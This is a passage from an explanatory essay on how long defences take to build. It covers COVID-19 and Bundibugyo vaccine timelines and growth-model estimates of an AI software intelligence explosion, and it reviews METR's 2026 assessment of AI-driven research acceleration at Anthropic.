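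After authorisation, the vaccines still had to reach people. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, note that shortages made the world miss the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of people by the end of 2021. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by then. Conventional mRNA vaccines also need ultra-cold storage, as CEPI's *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026) explains, and many remote clinics have no suitable freezers. For much of the world, the lead time was therefore closer to two years than to eleven months.

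Better research could shorten some of these stages. The most useful advance would probably be a blood measurement that reliably predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected, because regulators could then approve a vaccine without waiting for volunteers to fall ill. Researchers have agreed on such measurements for only a few diseases. Regulators can also move faster once they know a vaccine technology well. Moderna's version for the Omicron variant, for example, went from the change of strain to approval in nine weeks.

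Other stages are harder to speed up. Rare side effects show up only after many people have had the vaccine, and immunity takes weeks to develop however the vaccine is designed. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would speed up efficacy trials, but it is ethically difficult when doctors have no reliable treatment. Factories have to be built, staffed and inspected, and governments have to agree on who gets the first doses. More money and better planning can shorten this work, but it still takes time.

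### The years before January 2020

The eleven months followed decades of research. The main problem with mRNA as a medicine was that the body treated it as an invader and responded with inflammation. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of mRNA's building blocks largely prevented this. They shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2023. Other researchers spent years developing the tiny fat droplets that carry mRNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved the first RNA medicine to use them.

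Coronavirus research mattered just as much. After the outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, scientists learned that the spike was the right part of the virus to target. The spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies work best against the shape it has before entry. In 2017 a team that included government scientists published a way to hold the MERS spike in that shape by changing two of its amino acids. Both mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used the same method. Oxford researchers had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the same carrier virus they later used for COVID-19.

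The lead time was about fifteen years, measured from the 2005 discovery. This isn't a lead time in the strict sense, because nobody decided in 2005 to prepare for COVID-19, but a laboratory starting from nothing in January 2020 could not have finished a vaccine in eleven months. The world was also lucky that the new virus belonged to a family people had studied. But nobody had a vaccine ready for any human coronavirus, partly because funding for SARS and MERS stayed low after those outbreaks ended.

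### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a target of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days after officials declare a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, leads the vaccine work.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) judged that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for the priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29 per cent in the 2024 financial year. The US government, the largest funder for most of these diseases, ended 22 mRNA projects in August 2025. Hantaan virus, which the Secretariat had just added to its list, had no approved product of any kind and no candidate in human trials.

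A real test began four months later, on 15 May, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola epidemics. Two days later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. No approved vaccine existed, but researchers knew a good deal about the virus family. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that a manufacturer in India took 14 days to make enough vaccine for the first trials. The first volunteers received doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic of 2014.

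CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that on day 100 two vaccines were in early safety trials and none was close to general use. An existing Ebola vaccine, which might give some protection, entered an efficacy trial in October. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined that trial on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). That was day 197 of the emergency, about as long as the COVID-19 vaccines took to get from the genome to efficacy testing.

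The outbreak grew less than a tenth as fast as COVID-19 had in Europe, but the vaccines still came too late to prevent thousands of deaths. *The 100-Day Imperative*, by CEPI's chief executive (Hatchett, 2026), counted 550 confirmed cases in the country as of 9 June. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reported 12,366 by 29 November, with 6,082 deaths. Confirmed cases therefore doubled every five or six weeks on average.

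Vaccine design caused little of this delay. CEPI describes laboratories that had survivors' blood samples but lost time arranging permission to move them across borders. In August, CEPI was still asking for $128 million to keep the vaccine programme on schedule. Fighting also makes the work harder, and more than 100 armed groups are thought to be active in eastern Congo. During an earlier Ebola outbreak there, from 2018 to 2020, doctors had a well-matched vaccine from the first day. By Hatchett's account, the outbreak still lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people.

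### How people recovered

Governments had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that countries differed in how much they tested and how they certified deaths. Researchers therefore prefer to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* gives 5.89 million for 2020 and 9.97 million for 2021, a total of about 15.9 million. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 18.2 million for the two years. On the lower total, the pandemic killed about one person in 500.

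Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million when they fit their model to excess deaths. In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) estimate that vaccines prevented only about 2.5 million deaths through 2024, mainly because they assume that the disease was less deadly and that protection was weaker.

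Societies kept working throughout, and vaccines were only part of the reason. Most people survived infection and gained some immunity, which made their next infection less dangerous. People also protected themselves without being ordered to. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that Sweden would have had about 53,500 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic if nobody had changed their behaviour. It had 3,271, mostly because people chose to be cautious, although an early government closure might have halved that number. The virus also could not study a country's defences and plan a way round them, although it did evolve, and some variants spread faster or partly evaded immunity.

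Britain was also lucky that the Omicron variant, which appeared in late 2021, was less severe than earlier variants. It spread so easily that more than 30,000 people in Britain died with COVID-19 over the following months despite widespread vaccination. The UK inquiry notes that the results would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as the earlier variants.

Far worse epidemics have also left survivors able to rebuild. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within about five years, yet farming, trade and most governments carried on. The outcome was different when an epidemic coincided with an invasion. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and much of the population. Spanish soldiers and their local allies captured the city the next year, and the many Aztecs who had survived the disease lost control of their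 future.

### Engineered pathogens

There would be less reason to expect a recovery from a deliberately engineered pathogen, because attackers could plan. They could choose a pathogen to which few people are immune, release it where doctors were unlikely to notice it quickly, and try again if the first attack failed. They might also try to make a virus that both spreads easily and kills, whereas natural selection favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill.

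It is uncertain how close anyone is to doing this. The US National Academies judged in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that AI tools could help design simple things such as toxins but that none could yet design a new virus. Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025 researchers in California reported that they had used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of them worked. A virus that can cause a human pandemic is much harder to design, and someone would still need the skill to make it.

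Assessments from 2026 describe the risk as growing. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warned in its January report that AI design tools could make it easier to create new or modified pathogens, but could also help researchers find vaccines faster. Hatchett said the same at a biosecurity conference in June. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These warnings are good reasons to prepare, but they give no probability that an attack would succeed or that survivors could not recover from one.

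Much of what protected people from COVID-19 would also work against an engineered disease, because the disease would still have to spread from person to person and its makers could not steer it after release. The greater danger to recovery is that a much deadlier disease might keep essential workers at home. In 2020 power stations, farms and water plants kept running because their staff faced a small risk of death and mostly went to work. About half of the confirmed Bundibugyo patients have died. If a disease that deadly spread as easily as COVID-19, staff would need protection they trusted within days, long before a vaccine was ready. Respirators and air filters, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin has urged governments to use more widely, can provide this protection only if they are made and distributed beforehand. That work can start without knowing which pathogen is coming.

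## A growth model of AI improving its own software

Fermi could measure how close the pile was to its threshold, and epidemiologists could count cases. Nobody has yet watched AI research run without people, so estimates of how it would go come from growth models, which economists built to explain why technology advances at the speed it does. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply such a model to AI. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and R&D is research and development.)

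In the model, AI has just become able to do every task in AI research, and nobody adds any chips from then on. All further progress has to come from software, defined broadly as better algorithms, training methods and data, plus better ways of connecting a finished model to tools. In reality, chips would almost certainly keep arriving. But a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a chip plant takes years to build, so if software alone can produce an explosion, the time it takes to build chip plants gives no protection.

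Their toy example starts with a company that runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

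Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes about five weeks. The times shrink so fast that any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. The dividing line between these outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

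### The threshold at r = 1

The same reasoning works without papers. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. (If an improvement makes each AI researcher more capable, it counts as however many extra copies would be equally useful.) Let *E* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Returns to research, *r*, is the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles once. The threshold then follows in four steps:

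1. *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*, so *E* is proportional to *S*^(1/*r*).
2. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to *S*, because better software means more researchers.
3. The growth rate of *E* is the effort added each month divided by the effort so far. It therefore scales as *S* divided by *S*^(1/*r*), which is *S*^(1 − 1/*r*).
4. In percentage terms *S* grows *r* times as fast as *E*, so its growth rate also scales as *S*^(1 − 1/*r*).

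If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and software improves faster as it gets better. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at the same pace, much as a reactor holds steady when *k* is 1.

Under this formula, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling time of four months.

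| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | When progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | After 10 doublings, about 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | After 20 doublings, about 33 months |
| 1.0 | The same | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | Never; the fifth doubling takes eight months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and twenty about a million times. So a value slightly above 1 gives a tenfold acceleration only if software has enormous room to improve.

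When *r* is 1.5, the formula taken literally reaches infinity after about 19 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes this would happen. Something would interrupt the process first, and such a model is useful if it fits the period before the interruption.

A value below 1 might not leave people much time. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and software takes one month to double just after automation. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in today's best AI systems, which comes partly from more and better chips. In this example, the systems improving at that rate can already do all of AI research.

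### Evidence for r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything by comparing how fast a field improves with how fast its research effort grows. For example, the median algorithm in a large survey of computer science became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4. The Forethought paper recommends taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt", since most of those programmers were not inventing algorithms.

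The best data come from image recognition, where the research organisation Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Its median estimate of *r* for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning to play video games from limited data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

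In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from 1.4 and adjust it five times, because none of these fields matches the situation of a company full of automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
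| Developers make further gains after the main training run | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing in number | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find between now and automation | 1.2 |

The final value of *r* is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first correction doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without it, the other corrections would bring *r* down to about 0.6, well below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden reflect the uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

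*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives newer estimates. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought. It uses work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38.

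Chan and colleagues list reasons why such estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. Counting people who publish papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. The estimates could instead be too low if even a very large number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, because more capable AI would then add more to research than the estimates imply.

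On this evidence, *r* is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it, but the evidence is much weaker than what Fermi had from the nightly counts at the pile.

### The other inputs

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up after automation. Davidson and Houlden add three more inputs to estimate how much progress would fit into a year.

The first is the initial speed-up, the jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as the point where AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives a company 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because the copies share the same chips for their experiments and many would duplicate one another's work. A simple economic calculation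 gives a factor of 15. Five AI researchers also estimated the gain in overall AI progress. Their direct estimates imply a factor of about 10 for software, and their separate estimates for each source of the gain imply 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, since even the best algorithm can only get so much out of a given amount of hardware. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ computing operations, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for everything a human brain does in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They think a well-designed system could go far beyond the brain, which receives little data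 in a lifetime, spends much of its time on things other than work, and sends its signals slowly. In total, they allow for efficiency to improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, which is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year. They acknowledge that some of this estimate is guesswork. The largest gain they could find in the historical record was about a hundredfold over three years.

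They also assume that *r* falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

The remaining input, *p*, describes diminishing returns to parallel work. Nine researchers can't finish a one-person project in a ninth of the time, or run nine times as many experiments on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden's median for *p* is 0.3, so a company that doubled its research workforce overnight would make progress only about 23 per cent faster (2^0.3). Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. In the earlier table, *p* is 1, so doubling the workforce doubles the pace. With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 in the table, so progress accelerates much more slowly.

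### What the probabilities mean

Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew random values for all four inputs and recorded how much AI progress occurred in each simulation, measured in years of overall progress at the recent pace. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to chips, so software alone must make six years' worth of its usual gains to equal three years of overall progress.

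| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Each percentage is the share of simulated futures that contain a period of progress that fast. Every simulation starts with AI that has already automated AI research, so the percentages don't estimate whether or when that will happen. The simulations also assume that the company never pauses to run safety tests, get legal advice or let its staff catch up, and that extra effective computing keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. The model doesn't cover whether people stay in control. The paper separately gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, which follows directly from the range chosen for *r*.

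About three years of progress separated GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent for a paragraph, from ChatGPT. The simulations start with AI that already matches the human researchers it replaces. If engineers started building a defence on the day of full automation and finished it in eleven months, as fast as the first COVID-19 vaccine, it would more likely than not face AI about three years of progress ahead of the systems they designed it for.

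Most of the one-year result comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress, and little comes from the feedback. If software improved six times as fast as before for a year, it would deliver three years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden's distribution puts the probability of a jump at least that large at about 60 per cent, almost exactly their headline figure. Ten years of progress in one year would require a jump of at least twentyfold, which has a probability of about 17 per cent, again close to the full model's result. If every input takes its median value, with the limit of software 44 doublings away, the feedback raises the pace by less than a fifth before progress starts to slow.

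The feedback matters much more for the four-month figures. At a constant pace, making three years' progress in four months would require an eighteenfold jump, which has a probability of about 20 per cent. The full model gives a 40 per cent chance of that much progress. The extra probability comes from simulations in which *r* is high and each improvement sharply speeds up the next. Expecting a takeoff of a few months therefore depends on assuming a high *r*, while a year of very rapid progress could happen with *r* at 1 or even slightly below.

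Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages. They are more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster and might be ten times faster, but would not be thirty times faster without a major change in how AI works. This general picture stayed the same when they tested a version in which AI takes over research gradually, so that earlier systems use up some of the easy gains before full automation.

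### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result from the same family of models. About 17 months after full automation, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In their model, software quality, *A*, grows as d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β)*E*^λ. *E* is the research labour at work at a given moment, whereas in the derivation above it was the total so far. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation, labour is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate scales as *A*^(λ−β), and *r* is λ/β.

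Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace. After nine doublings, which take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take a little over five weeks.

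The arithmetic is sound, but a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling a company's researchers would make its progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time get in one another's way. Davidson and Houlden's equivalent figure, which also allows for the shortage of chips, is 0.3. With a λ of 0.3 and the same *r*, progress takes about 40 doublings and six years to become ten times faster.

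On the other hand, Chan and colleagues leave out the initial jump and start from today's pace. Yet they estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run enough AI to do the work of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than current models. With Davidson and Houlden's median jump, the first doubling would take about 17 days.

Both calculations show that progress could become very fast, but for nearly opposite reasons. One has a large jump followed by weak feedback, and the other has no jump and very strong feedback. Their agreement therefore supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because evidence against the large jump would undermine the first calculation and evidence against the high λ would undermine the second.

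### Experiments need chips

A sceptic can accept this algebra and still doubt the explosion, because AI research also requires experiments. Researchers have to test new training methods on chips, and if the number of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers would be waiting for the same machines.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how readily a company uses more of one when the other becomes relatively expensive. If it is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, they eventually add almost nothing unless computing power grows too.

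Whitfill and Wu set up the calculation in two ways and get contradictory results. The simpler one compares researchers with total computing power for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. The other compares researchers with the number of experiments they can run near the size of the best current model. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in economic theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments. Software progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

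The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages while the best models became much larger. Companies bought far more computing per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But experiments near the size of the best model required more chips every year, and the price of running one rose faster than wages.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They had only one report of the ratio of research computing to training computing, for OpenAI in 2024, so they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing on research as on training. For the calculation about large experiments, this means assuming that companies could always run the same number of them, even though that number is one of the things the calculation is supposed to compare. The simpler calculation has better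 data, but its answer changed when the size of the training runs was taken into account, which should not have happened if it were the right calculation.

Davidson and Houlden take a middle position by setting the elasticity to 1, so extra thinking always helps, but by less and less.

Supporters of the explosion reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. For example, an improved algorithm might let researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. But the same improvement also makes the best model more powerful, and if researchers have to test ideas on something close to the best model, they still can't run any more tests than before.

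A better reply is that researchers may not need to run large experiments. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The Forethought paper adds that automated researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and work on tools and prompts, which need little computing. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments raises the starting level without removing the bottleneck. To sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Nobody has published the data that would show whether it can, though AI companies could collect them by checking how often results from small models hold up in large ones.

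### Training takes months

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI required a run that long, there would be at most four generations a year, no matter how clever the researchers were.

Ord argues mathematically that progress can become infinite at a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time is fixed, this never happens, even if each generation is a much bigger improvement than the last. This is easy to miss in the usual equations, which treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI were available at every moment. Ord concludes that a period of accelerating progress would probably end when researchers could no longer shorten the time between generations.

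The standard reply is that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. In an example from Forethought, training runs take two months, and then training becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to finish in about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. It could also improve an existing model with shorter rounds of further training, or give it better tools.

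Davidson and Houlden added this cost to their model by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. That is less surprising given that the initial jump accounts for most of that chance, and their estimate of the jump already allowed for training time. The result also assumes that companies can keep shortening training as much as they need, which Ord's argument gives reason to question. But even if progress never became infinitely fast, four generations of AI in a year would be enough to cause trouble for a world short of time, if each were a large step.

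### Naam's objection

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that current evidence suggests the feedback loop is far too weak to cause runaway growth. Naam calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The loop is weak because returns diminish, as ideas get harder to find and keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

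The growth model already includes diminishing returns. They are why successive doublings in the toy example might need six papers, then 18, and *r* measures how severe they are. Naam's objection therefore works only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI can make up for, which is an empirical question.

Part of the disagreement may be about whether to measure the feedback loop as it is now or as it would be under full automation. Until AI does most of the research, a slightly better model adds only slightly to total effort. Grace gives the example of a faster search engine, which saved Google hardly any labour. Under full automation, doubling the software doubles the research workforce. A loop that is several times too weak today could cross the threshold as AI takes over more tasks, without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

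Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this transition more carefully. They break the loop into links, such as the effect of better AI on research and the effect of research on AI, and estimate how strongly each responds to the one before. Multiplying the responses gives the strength of the whole loop, so one weak link can hold it back. Like Naam, they conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but they find that it seems to be getting stronger. They also allow for AI that improves at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other useful work.

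Two of the economists involved published a note through METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They describe several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They know least about how much advances in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms, the link that automation would change most.

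Naam's estimate is good evidence that a runaway had not begun by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about what would follow full automation, because the strength of today's loop depends heavily on the share of the work people still do. The next section covers measurements from inside AI companies that provide evidence of how quickly that share is changing.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right focus for discussions of AI safety (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In introducing the essay, he pointed out that AI is improving fast enough to become strongly superhuman without one. He may well be right about where AI ends up, but if a defence takes four years to build, it matters a great deal whether the next ten years of AI progress take ten years or one.

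### Feedback through chips

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip design and chip production, with a longer delay at each stage. A better algorithm can be in use within days, but a better chip design is no help until a factory has made the chips, and raising production means building more factories, along with the machines and power stations they need.

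These slower loops may be more likely to keep accelerating once they start. The authors think that feedback through software and chip design together would more likely than not accelerate, and that it would very likely accelerate eventually once AI could also expand chip production. Past progress in hardware somewhat supports this. The earlier Forethought paper cites an estimate, which it says may be too high, that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. More chips would also allow more experiments, easing a shortage that might otherwise stop a software explosion.

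A software explosion that stalled could therefore be followed by a slower one driven by hardware. The two could overlap, since companies will keep buying chips after AI automates its own research. The slower route would give defenders more time to build. It would also be easier to notice in advance, because governments can see a new chip plant by satellite years before it opens, while a better algorithm might leave no trace outside the company that found it.

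## AI-assisted research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The strength of today's feedback loop depends on how much AI research AI systems already do. AI companies usually keep evidence of this private, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR look at some of it.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its AI for the data analysis. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased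 models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them.

### The number behind "twice as fast"

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks so that people can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The year to October 2026 therefore brought roughly as much progress as two years at the old pace.

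That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range is wide because the index has no natural unit. If one model raises the share of tasks solved from 50 to 60 per cent, and a later one raises it from 90 to 95, which step was bigger depends on how much harder the last few tasks are, and METR had to assume an answer. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes steady progress look like acceleration.

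Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest one jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after. METR dated each internal model by the day most employees could use it, and the newest ones make that pattern hard to believe. However, Anthropic may have had a slow spell before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

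The benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because the best models now solve most of the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a forecasting study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. A doubling at one company falls well short of that, but it came within fifteen months.

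### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation other than AI. The team thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

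Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

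The redactions matter most for judging whether AI progress is near a threshold where it becomes self-sustaining. The public can see that scores rose faster, but judging this also requires knowing what limits research now and how close those limits are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding largely on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not settle the question.

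METR disclosed other weak points. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR could also lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That check would have given some idea of whether work on controlling AI was also benefiting from the speedup.

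### Anthropic's figures and its policy threshold

Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

Extrapolating like this is risky because companies hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter could take much longer to automate than the first. The first quarter of the work may also account for much less than a quarter of the value. METR found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a later date than Todd. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he puts the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028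 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people.

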